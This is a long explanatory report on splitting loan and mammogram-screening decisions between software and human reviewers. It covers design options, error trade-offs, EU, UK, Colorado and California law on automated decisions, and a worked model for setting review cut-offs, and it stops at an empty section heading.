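# Dividing decisions between machines and human reviewers in banking and healthcare: design, accountability and evidence

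## What a hybrid decision is

In a hybrid decision, software settles or shapes some steps and a person settles or checks others. Banks use such processes to grant or refuse credit, screening programmes use them to read X-rays, and health insurers use them to decide which treatments to pay for. The software may be a statistical model trained on past cases or a list of fixed rules. The reviewer is the person who checks, confirms or changes what the software produces, such as a loan officer or a radiologist. People in both industries often speak of a "human in the loop", but the phrase does not specify where in the process the person acts or whether they can still change anything.

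### A personal loan

Suppose a customer asks a bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. She enters her income, rent and existing debts. If she does this at a branch, a front-desk employee helps her and can catch a mistyped figure. The next few steps run without human supervision. The bank's system requests a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people have paid their bills and loans. The bank's own software then combines that score with other data to estimate the risk that she will default.

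*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of interview research by Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes the next step as a traffic light. Green means immediate approval, red means immediate refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who reads the file and makes the final decision. To use invented numbers, a bank's system might automatically approve applications with an estimated risk below 3%, refuse those above 8%, and pass the rest to an analyst. The range between the two cut-offs is the review band, and passing a case to a person is an escalation.

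The last step is the notice that tells the customer the result. A customer who doesn't know why she was refused has little basis for requesting a review. HIIG found that consumers often do not know the reasons for a lender's decision, and expected the revised European Consumer Credit Directive to require plain explanations from 2026.

A person can therefore change the outcome at the front desk, before the data are entered, and in the yellow band. Front-desk staff see the score but normally have no authority to change a clear red or green. René Stephan, an adviser to business customers, told the researchers about an exception involving parents on parental leave, to whom he would never have expected the bank to offer a mortgage. A caseworker told him that their situation was understandable and that he should process the application manually. If the system had pointed towards refusal, this was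 an override, a reviewer's decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. The caseworker relied on soft information, which is knowledge about a case that is hard to put into data fields. Stephan's account shows that at least one bank allows such exceptions, but HIIG does not count how often staff make them, and this one depended on the adviser thinking to ask.

### A screening mammogram

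A radiographer takes X-ray images of both breasts, usually two of each. In many European programmes, two radiologists then read every examination separately, and if they disagree, they discuss the case or bring in a third colleague. When AI software is used, it scores each examination before the radiologists read it, for example from 1 to 10, based on how suspicious the images look. It may also outline the suspicious spots. The score can also determine how many radiologists read the examination, as in the Swedish MASAI trial, where one radiologist read most examinations and two read those with the highest scores.

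Each reader either gives the all-clear or recalls the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Scoring and routing are automatic in this arrangement, but a radiologist looks at the images before any result goes out, and can recall a woman with a low score or clear one with a high score. After a recall, more people examine the woman and can correct a false alarm, but after an all-clear, nobody is due to look again until the next screening round, often two or three years later, unless she notices a symptom.

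### Five ways to divide the work

In a *recommendation design*, a person decides every case with advice from the machine. For example, software may mark suspicious spots for a radiologist who reads all the images, or suggest an answer on a loan officer's screen. This saves at most a few minutes per case. Every case has a human reviewer, but the design includes no check on how carefully that person looks. A loan officer who agrees with the software in 99 of 100 cases may have read them all and found it right 99 times, or may have stopped reading most of them carefully.

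A *triage design* uses a score to decide how much human attention a case gets, and clear cases may get none. Examples are the traffic light and score-based reading of mammograms. Triage can save a lot of work. Ten thousand examinations with two readers each take 20,000 readings, but if nine in ten need only one reader, the total falls to 11,000. The weakness is that a case can get a clear score that is wrong, and so miss human review. If the bureau has filed a stranger's unpaid debt under the customer's name, her application may come out solidly red and no analyst will see it. Triage works well to the extent that the software's errors fall inside the review band, which a bank cannot simply assume.

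Under *one-way automation* the machine may approve alone, but only a person may refuse. The bank would still approve green applications automatically, but would send red ones to an analyst along with the yellow. This saves work on easy approvals but leaves wrong approvals unchecked. In lending it protects the applicant, since software alone can never turn her down. The equivalent in screening would be software that issues all-clears by itself while radiologists handle every possible recall. That would leave the patient exposed, because nobody would check an all-clear that missed a cancer. Anyone who borrows a design from the other sector therefore needs to work out again which answer is safe to leave unchecked.

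*Review after the decision* means that the machine decides and a human reviews the decision only if the affected person asks. Reviewers spend time only on contested cases, which keeps costs low. It leaves out everyone who does not ask, including people who did not understand the notice or assumed that an appeal was hopeless. It also misses nearly all wrong approvals, because few people contest an approval. For mammograms it would be close to useless as the only safeguard, because a woman with a wrong all-clear has no reason to complain until she has symptoms.

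In *sampled review*, the machine decides and people check a random share of its decisions. Suppose a lender approves 10,000 loans automatically and 200 of them break its own lending rules. A check of 500 random files will find about 10 of those and miss about 190. This gives the lender an estimate of the error rate, here 2% give or take roughly one percentage point, and a reason to repair the system, but it does little for people whose files have already been processed and were not checked.

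An organisation can combine these designs. A bank might use triage for new applications, review refusals on request and check a sample of its automatic approvals every month.

### The two errors, and who bears them

A false approval accepts a case that turns out badly, and a false refusal rejects one that would have gone well. In screening, the equivalent errors are a wrong all-clear and an unnecessary recall. Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a test or a reader avoids these errors. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases (future defaulters, women with cancer) that the test or reader flags, and specificity is the share of good cases that it lets through.

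If 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them would default, a cut-off that refuses 70 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900 has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. The bank approves 840 people, of whom 30 default, a rate of under 4%. It never learns that 90 of the people it refused would have repaid, because people who get no loan leave no repayment record. Researchers call this problem selective labels. A stricter cut-off would mean fewer defaults but more refusals of people who would have repaid, and a looser one would do the reverse. A reviewer therefore adds accuracy only by telling apart cases that the score does not separate.

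In screening, the bad cases are much rarer. Suppose 50 of 10,000 women have cancer. A reader with 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity finds 40 of the cancers, misses 10, and recalls 398 healthy women. Of the 438 women recalled, about one in eleven has cancer, although the reader is right in nearly 96% of all cases. High overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the errors that matter most.

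Suppose the same programme adds a second reader who is equally good and errs independently, and recalls any woman whom either reader flags. The two readers then find 48 of the 50 cancers, but the programme also recalls 780 healthy women, nearly twice as many as with one reader. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because two radiologists tend to miss the same faint tumours, and a radiologist who has seen the software's score is no longer judging separately from the software.

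Wrong decisions harm different people in each sector. When a bank wrongly approves a loan, the bank loses money and the borrower has a debt she cannot pay and a damaged credit record. When it wrongly refuses one, the applicant bears most of the harm, while the bank forgoes a profit that never appears in its books. In cancer screening, the patient bears the medical harm of either error. A missed cancer delays her treatment, and an unnecessary recall causes anxiety and perhaps leads to a needle biopsy. The sectors also differ in how they learn of their errors. Lenders find out which approved borrowers default, but not which refused applicants would have repaid. Screening programmes learn of an unnecessary recall within weeks, but may learn of a missed cancer only when the woman falls ill.

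### What the reviewer is there for

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led to a different answer. It can lead a reviewer to confirm a wrong refusal, or to miss a tumour because the software did not mark it.

Some bank employees interviewed by HIIG did not know whether the system they used ran on fixed rules or on AI, or what its limits were. HIIG warns that such staff may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much. This danger is plausible but unmeasured, since interviews about working habits cannot show how many decisions went wrong.

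Defenders of human review often claim both that a person catches the machine's errors and that a person can answer for the result, which means explaining it and taking the consequences if it was wrong. Either claim can be true without the other. An officer who signs 200 files a day has put their name to every decision but may have caught no errors. A team that samples files may find a serious fault in the software without any of its members being answerable for a particular loan.

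The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, addressed both problems in October 2026, when it published examples of good and poor practice with AI. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise, which bears on whether reviewers catch errors. It also found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was in charge, so staff had no clear way to challenge a decision when risks emerged, a problem that reading individual files more carefully would not have fixed.

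Some people in the financial industry doubt that having a person review each case is the right safeguard for AI agents, meaning software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little prompting. At three meetings that the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Their suggestion is mainly about catching errors. A firm that followed it would still have to name someone to answer for the outcome.

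### How far firms have automated

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in UK finance on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, which included questions about agents, 80% use agents to support decisions, 46% have agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions. These categories overlap. Only 2%, about two firms, have agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% let agents approve customer outcomes or plan to in the coming year.

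These are shares of firms, so they do not measure how many loans a machine decided. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), came closer by counting individual uses of AI. It found some automated decision-making in 55% of them. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones, as in a triage design. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of uses. This figure and the 2% reported in 2026 do not show a trend, because the first is a share of uses and the second a share of firms. The rise in overall AI use from 75% of firms in 2024 also needs care, because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out.

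Both surveys probably understate how many lending decisions are already made without a person. HIIG notes that most creditworthiness checks still use rigid if-then rules and that adaptive AI is not yet common in them. A bank with a rule-based system may report no autonomous AI and still automatically reject every application rated red.

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (July 2026) describes retail finance as moving from services led by people towards delegated ones, and reports that one in five UK adults is already open to AI making decisions for them.

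These surveys do not cover hospitals or screening programmes. The 2024 edition does include health insurers in its insurance group, where 95% of firms used AI, the highest share of any sector. That figure counts every use of AI, however minor, and does not measure how often software alone approves or refuses a claim.

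## When the law requires a person in the decision

Before dividing the work, a bank or hospital has to find out whether the law lets software decide alone, and what a person must do for their involvement to count. The answers depend on where it operates. EU law restricts decisions made by software alone, while UK law now mostly allows them with safeguards. The United States has no general federal rule for credit, but Colorado and California have written their own rules.

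European and British data protection law both refer to solely automated decisions, which are those taken without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful if a person actually took part in the decision and had the information, competence and authority to change the result.

### The EU's Article 22

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

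Under the article's three exceptions, a machine may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision, so the minimum is review after the decision. A solely automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a hospital cannot rely on the contract exception alone.

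Lenders tend to rely on the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be "necessary" for the contract. The EU's data protection authorities read that word narrowly in their 2018 *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*. They say full automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work, but accept that a very large volume of applications can make it necessary. A lender with 5,000 online applications a day therefore has a better case than one with 20.

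The same guidelines explain what a person must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's result without influencing it does not meet this standard.

The designs in the previous section fare differently under this test. In the traffic-light bank, the automatic refusals and approvals count as solely automated, but the yellow cases do not, provided the analyst really examines them. Under one-way automation, refusals fall outside the article on the same condition. Under sampled review, decisions on files that nobody sampled are still solely automated.

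### When a score is itself the decision

In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice addressed a credit bureau's argument that only the lender decides. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When the applicant asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights of the different factors secret, and said that its clients took the decisions. A lender, in turn, might argue that a bureau's score is only advice.

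The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the bureau would not have to explain it because the bureau had not formally made a decision.

The ruling sets no percentage for "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. A lender can check how strongly it relies on the score by counting how many applicants with poor scores it approves. If it approves 1 in 100, it plainly relies on the score, but strong reliance is much harder to argue if analysts approve 40 in 100 after reading the files. A loan officer's signature does not settle whether the lender draws strongly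 on the score, because the officer may sign whatever the score implies. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells risk scores to hospitals, though the Court was ruling on credit.

In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. It may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the score would have passed the threshold if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it has to show them to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs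 the company's interests against the customer's. A lender that buys scores should ask its supplier for this kind of information before signing the contract, since its reviewers will need it too.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The new text would list the cases in which solely automated decisions are lawful, in place of a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a firm can use the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. That would remove most of the dispute about "necessary", including an applicant's argument that the bank could have had someone read her file. The rewrite has no effect until the European Parliament and the Council of member states adopt it, so for now a lender has to design for the existing text.

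### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead sets duties for the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, whether or not a person takes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency patients by urgency. AI in medical devices is also high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval before sale.

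Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should stay aware of. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

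Neither article requires a person to decide every case. A bank could meet both by having trained staff watch approval rates, investigate odd patterns and switch the model off when it fails, but it would still need an exception under Article 22 for each automatic refusal. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that run only on rules written by people, and HIIG found such if-then rules in most creditworthiness checks. A lender with a purely rule-based system may therefore have no duties under the AI Act but still fall under Article 22, which covers any automated processing of personal data.

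Neither oversight duty applies yet, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

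The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington.

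Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and applying this test requires considering how far the decision rests on profiling. Under Article 22B, a decision that uses health data or other sensitive data can be solely automated only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. For every significant automated decision, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

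The British change matters less for an ordinary online loan than it seems to, because a lender using the EU's contract exception must already offer applicants human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The main difference is that a British lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary. Supporters can point to faster decisions and less legal uncertainty, but the change harms people who never challenge a wrong refusal.

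On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) gives a two-part test, which is met when a decision has no meaningful human involvement and has a legal or similarly significant effect. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the guidance, a reviewer should take an active part and have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as human involvement, because designers finish their work before any real applicant appears and so cannot influence a particular outcome.

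Under the draft, a system that merely applies rules already set by people, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type, falls outside the articles. This exclusion may not cover a bank's credit cut-offs, because a credit score is an assessment of a particular person and a card's type is not. The ICO also recognises that the same decision, such as automatically freezing an account, can be significant for one customer and trivial for another. If a bank cannot reliably tell these customers apart, the ICO encourages it to apply the safeguards to all of them.

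The ICO worked with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many called their recruitment software "decision support" when, according to Inside Privacy, there was often no meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily and none of the evidence concerns loans, so it can't be used to estimate how often banks make the same mistake. But a bank can make it by calling its lending software decision support when loan officers sign whatever the software recommends.

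The finding also casts doubt on the official figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO thinks the figure is low partly because many systems keep some human involvement. Its recruitment work suggests another reason, that some firms count token involvement as real. In a separate survey of firms using AI, 84% said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. That survey covers all kinds of AI use, and checking an output is a weaker requirement than being able to change a decision about someone.

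The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. In June the ICO still presented the text as a draft and said it would withdraw the old guidance once it had finished the new version. Anyone relying on the draft should check whether the ICO has since changed it.

### The United States: Colorado

No general federal law gives a refused borrower the right to have a person look at her application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the reasons for the refusal, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute errors in a bureau's file, but a lender can comply with both without anyone reading the application. Several states restrict how health insurers use software to refuse coverage for treatment. Colorado has the most detailed state law on human review in lending.

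Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. The AI company xAI had sued to stop the earlier law, and the federal government moved to join the case. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, think the governor was probably responding to this pressure.

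Colorado's AI law covers decisions in lending, insurance, health care, housing, jobs, education and public benefits when a system's output is more than a minor factor in the decision and affects the outcome. Such a decision is still covered if a human reviews it, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out. This is the main difference from Europe and the UK, where the special rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved.

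Colorado's October 2026 draft rules would presume that a tool's output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its score or recommendation and the decision matched it. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of a tool that scores staff for promotion, where the presumption holds even if the manager also interviews everyone and reads their files. The August draft could already have required firms to keep evidence that a person had judged independently, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 26 October, some speakers wanted the test to depend on how far the person had relied on the software, while others defended the presumption. The objection to the presumption has some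 force, because agreement alone doesn't show whether the person judged independently. But a regulator can see the score and the decision, and can see the person's reasoning only if somebody wrote it down.

After an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or much worse prices or terms, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The consumer may have wrong personal data corrected, and may ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. The law requires the reviewer to be trained for the job and to have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also understand the system's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output.

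The last requirement is the hardest to check. Speakers at the October hearing disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome. Counting changed outcomes is simple, but it would penalise a reviewer for upholding correct refusals.

The company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". On 19 November the Colorado Department of Law adopted rules that narrow the phrase's meaning. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the relevant factors include the possible harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence. If a review costs 50 dollars in staff time, a lender might be able to justify declining it for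 a 200-dollar credit line, but would struggle to do so for a mortgage.

Banks have no general exemption from Colorado's rules. A creditor does not have to send a second notice if its federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements, but applicants it refuses still have the right to ask for review. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that a bank cannot use the exceptions for financial data in Colorado's privacy law to avoid correcting an applicant's data.

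Health care has much broader exemptions. Most of the law does not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which include most hospitals and health plans. Healthcare providers must operate from a location in Colorado to qualify for this exemption. Exempt organisations need only give patients a general notice that they use such technology, plus fuller disclosures if software helps decide who gets financial assistance. Medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration are also exempt from most of the law. Insurers covered by Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms are treated as complying with this one in their insurance business. Coloradans can therefore ask for a human review under this law if a model rejects their car loan application, but patients usually cannot if their hospital uses a model to rank its waiting list.

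The privacy group EPIC criticises these exemptions in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) and objects that individuals cannot sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to 20,000 dollars per violation, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a correctable violation before enforcement.

Business groups have the opposite complaint. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had not estimated the cost of compliance and had left too little time between the final rules and the start date. He asked for at least twelve months, a grace period or staged deadlines. His objection is mainly about timing, and he listed human review among the high-impact duties that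 could take effect first under a staged timetable.

Companies may get some of that time from the courts. An order in the xAI case, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request and may decide not to. A lender still has to prepare for 1 January, because the law takes effect then unless a court blocks it.

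### California

California's rules on automated decision-making take effect on the same day but cover fewer systems. They are part of the California Consumer Privacy Act, whose limits exclude many automated systems (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those on lending or health care. A business can avoid them by giving a person a real part in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If the technology is covered, the business must give consumers notice, access to information about how it used the technology, and in many cases a way to opt out. It can often offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the opt-out.

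The California test is close to Europe's, but it rarely applies to an ordinary bank loan. The state's privacy act exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal banking privacy law. That data includes most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. California's act also exempts much medical information. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) reports that Colorado's law covers various data that California's rules leave out, and predicts that it will influence AI policy more widely as a result.

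### Four hundred refusals a day

Suppose a lender's software refuses 400 applications a day and an employee confirms each refusal. The employee sees a name, a score and the word "refuse", but cannot open the file. Working seven hours without a break, the employee has 63 seconds per case. The legal question is whether each refusal is solely automated.

None of these laws sets a minimum review time. A radiologist who spent 63 seconds on a woman's mammogram, and could call her back for further tests, might well have played a meaningful part in the decision. The employee at the lender could have ten minutes per case and still learn nothing beyond what the software had already used.

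Under EU law, the refusals almost certainly count as solely automated, because the employee does not consider the relevant data and has no basis for changing a result. The lender therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 and has to offer human intervention to people who ask. If it only told applicants that a person had decided, it would probably be breaking the law 400 times a day.

The answer in the UK is the same under the ICO's draft test, but the consequences are milder. The lender may automate these refusals without showing that it needs to, as long as it uses no sensitive data and provides the safeguards. But the lender might treat the confirmations as human decisions and so never set up the safeguards.

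Colorado's new law applies whether or not the refusals are solely automated, because the score affects the outcome. A refused applicant can ask for a review, which this employee could not carry out without access to the primary evidence. The state's older privacy law divides decisions by human involvement, into "solely automated", "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing. The employee's work would probably count as "human reviewed", and Davis Wright Tremaine explains that people can opt out of both that category and the solely automated one. Many lenders may be exempt from this requirement under the privacy law's exceptions for financial data. In California, the employee's confirmation would not count as human involvement either, but the exemption for banking data would probably keep the loans outside the rules. In a state with no such law, the lender could remove the employee from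 the process and still comply with federal credit law.

The lender could have people properly review every refusal. At ten minutes per file, one person can review 42 cases in seven hours, so 400 refusals a day would take ten people. Or the lender could stop confirming every refusal and review only those where the applicant asks. If 5% ask, one person could spend 20 minutes on each of the 20 cases a day. UK and Colorado law allow this second arrangement, and EU law allows it where an exception applies. It costs less than reviewing every refusal but leaves the other 380 unchecked.

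### The rules side by side

The dates below are those that applied at the end of November 2026.

| Law | Who is covered | Trigger | What the person must be able to do | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations handling personal data in the EU, or offering services to people there | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Consider all relevant data and change the decision | May 2018; proposed rewrite has no effect until adopted |
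| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk AI, including credit scoring and many medical devices | Use of a high-risk system, even if a person decides | Understand the system, resist automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, stop it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations handling personal data under UK law | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Take an active part, understand the system's logic and limits, influence the outcome (ICO draft) | 5 February 2026 |
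| US federal credit law | Lenders and credit bureaus | No general trigger for human review | No general requirement | Not applicable |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Companies doing business in Colorado, including banks; most health bodies and insurers largely exempt | Software materially influences an important decision; review on request after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable | Consider primary evidence, understand the output, avoid defaulting to it, override the decision | 1 January 2027; court order restricts enforcement |
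| California's automated decision rules | Businesses under the state's privacy act; most bank loan data and much medical data exempt | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, change the decision | 1 January 2027 |

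## How to decide which cases go to a person

Where the law lets software settle some cases alone, the organisation still has to choose which ones. Lenders commonly do this with two cut-offs on a risk score. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a handbook for US federal bank examiners, notes that each bank sets cut-offs according to how much risk it will accept and decides where in the process to use the scores. A bank that knows what its errors cost and how well its reviewers judge can calculate where to set the cut-offs, but it has a few questions to answer before it uses any score.

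### Before using a score

When an error would be serious and hard to reverse, an organisation may want a person to review every case that could lead to it, whatever the score. A family wrongly refused a mortgage may lose the house because the seller will not wait for a complaint to succeed, and a missed cancer keeps growing. A wrongly blocked card payment is easy to undo, because the customer can confirm it by text message and pay a minute later.

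The file may also lack relevant information, as with the parents on parental leave in the first section. HIIG gives the example of property that an applicant could offer as security. Widening the yellow band would catch some of the applicants the model wrongly rates red because of such gaps, but a direct rule, such as escalating everyone who reports a recent change in income, is more reliable.

The number of cases matters too. A lender with 30 applications a month can have someone read them all. Even if it granted every loan and 3% of borrowers defaulted, it would see only about 11 defaults a year, far too few to test a model. A lender with 10,000 applications a month has plenty of data, but spending 15 minutes on each file would take 2,500 hours a month.

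Even a large lender can have little data on some groups of applicants. If 200 of its 50,000 past borrowers were recent immigrants and 3% of them defaulted, its model was trained on only six defaults from that group. Sending such applicants to a reviewer makes sense if the reviewer can find out more, for example by reading foreign bank statements. A reviewer who has only the same limited information will probably do no better than the model.

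### Calculating the review band

Let g be the gain from a good loan and l the loss from a bad one. A review costs c. The reviewer stops a share s of the bad loans and passes a share t of the good ones, so s and t are her sensitivity and specificity. The score supplies p, the probability that the applicant will default. On average, the lender's three options bring in:

- automatic approval: (1 − p)g − pl
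- automatic refusal: 0
- review: (1 − p)tg − p(1 − s)l − c

When a person reviews the files, the lender earns g on each good loan she approves, loses l on each bad loan she approves, and pays c for each file she reviews.

Review beats automatic approval when the losses it prevents (psl) exceed the profit it gives up on good applicants, (1 − p)(1 − t)g, plus its own cost. Solving for p gives the lower edge of the band:

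p > ((1 − t)g + c) / ((1 − t)g + sl)

Review beats automatic refusal when it brings in more than nothing, which gives the upper edge:

p < (tg − c) / (tg + (1 − s)l)

Suppose a good loan earns 100 euros, a bad one loses 900, and a review costs 10. The reviewer rejects 60% of bad loans and approves 90% of good ones. Loans should then go to the reviewer when the probability that they are bad is between 3.6% (20/550) and 17.8% (80/450).

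Without a reviewer, this lender would approve everyone below 10% risk and refuse everyone above it, because at 10% the expected gain and loss cancel out. Review is also worth most at 10%. If 1,000 applicants each have a 10% risk, approving them all earns 90,000 euros on the good loans and loses 90,000 on the bad ones, and refusing them all earns nothing. The reviewer passes 810 good applicants and 40 bad ones, which brings in 45,000 euros, or 35,000 after the cost of the reviews. With 1,000 applicants at 2% risk, the same reviewer would turn away 98 good customers to stop 12 bad ones, and after the cost of the reviews the bank would be 9,000 euros worse off than if it had approved everyone.

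The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| The case above | 3.6% | 17.8% |
| The reviewer stops only 30% of bad loans | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| The reviewer stops only 10% of bad loans | No band | No band |
| A review costs 20 euros | 5.5% | 15.6% |
| The loan is a tenth of the size (gain 10, loss 90) | No band | No band |
| A good loan counts as worth 200 euros | 5.4% | 31.5% |

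In this example, a reviewer who stops 10% of bad loans also stops 10% of good ones. She cannot tell them apart, so the bank pays 10 euros for a review that refuses loans at random. With these costs, a reviewer has to stop more than about 21% of bad loans before any file is worth sending to her. For the small loan, the 10-euro cost of a review uses up the whole gain, however good the reviewer is.

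The last row adds 100 euros for the value of a good loan to the borrower. Both edges move up, so the bank approves more people automatically and refuses fewer without a review. A bank that counts only its own profit will leave out this value and set its refusal cut-off too low from the applicant's point of view. A full account would also add the borrower's harm from a bad loan to l, which would move the edges back down.

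### When the reviewer's skill varies

The formulas assume that s and t are the same at every level of risk. These values must also describe how well the reviewer distinguishes between applicants with the same score, because she adds nothing by separating applicants whom the score already separates.

The analyst may be least skilled at judging the applicants the bank most wants her to review. Those at 10% risk might be as hard for her to judge as for the model, so that she stops only 20% of the bad loans instead of 60%. Each review at that risk would then lose the bank 1 euro, although reviews at 5% and 15% would still make money. The bank would do best to review two bands of applicants, one on either side of 10%, but it would discover this only by estimating s and t separately for each range of scores.

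Selective labels make s hard to estimate. To learn how many refused applicants would have defaulted, the bank would have to grant some loans that its reviewer wanted to refuse. The 60% used here is invented, and the section on lending covers what studies have measured among loan officers.

Triage can change the reviewer's skill. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, write that radiologists might find more cancers once software has removed the low-risk mammograms, because they would read fewer images, a larger share of these would show cancer, and they would know that the software had picked them out. For the same reasons, they might also recall more healthy women. A hospital that measured s and t before introducing triage should therefore measure them again afterwards.

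### When reviewers run out of time

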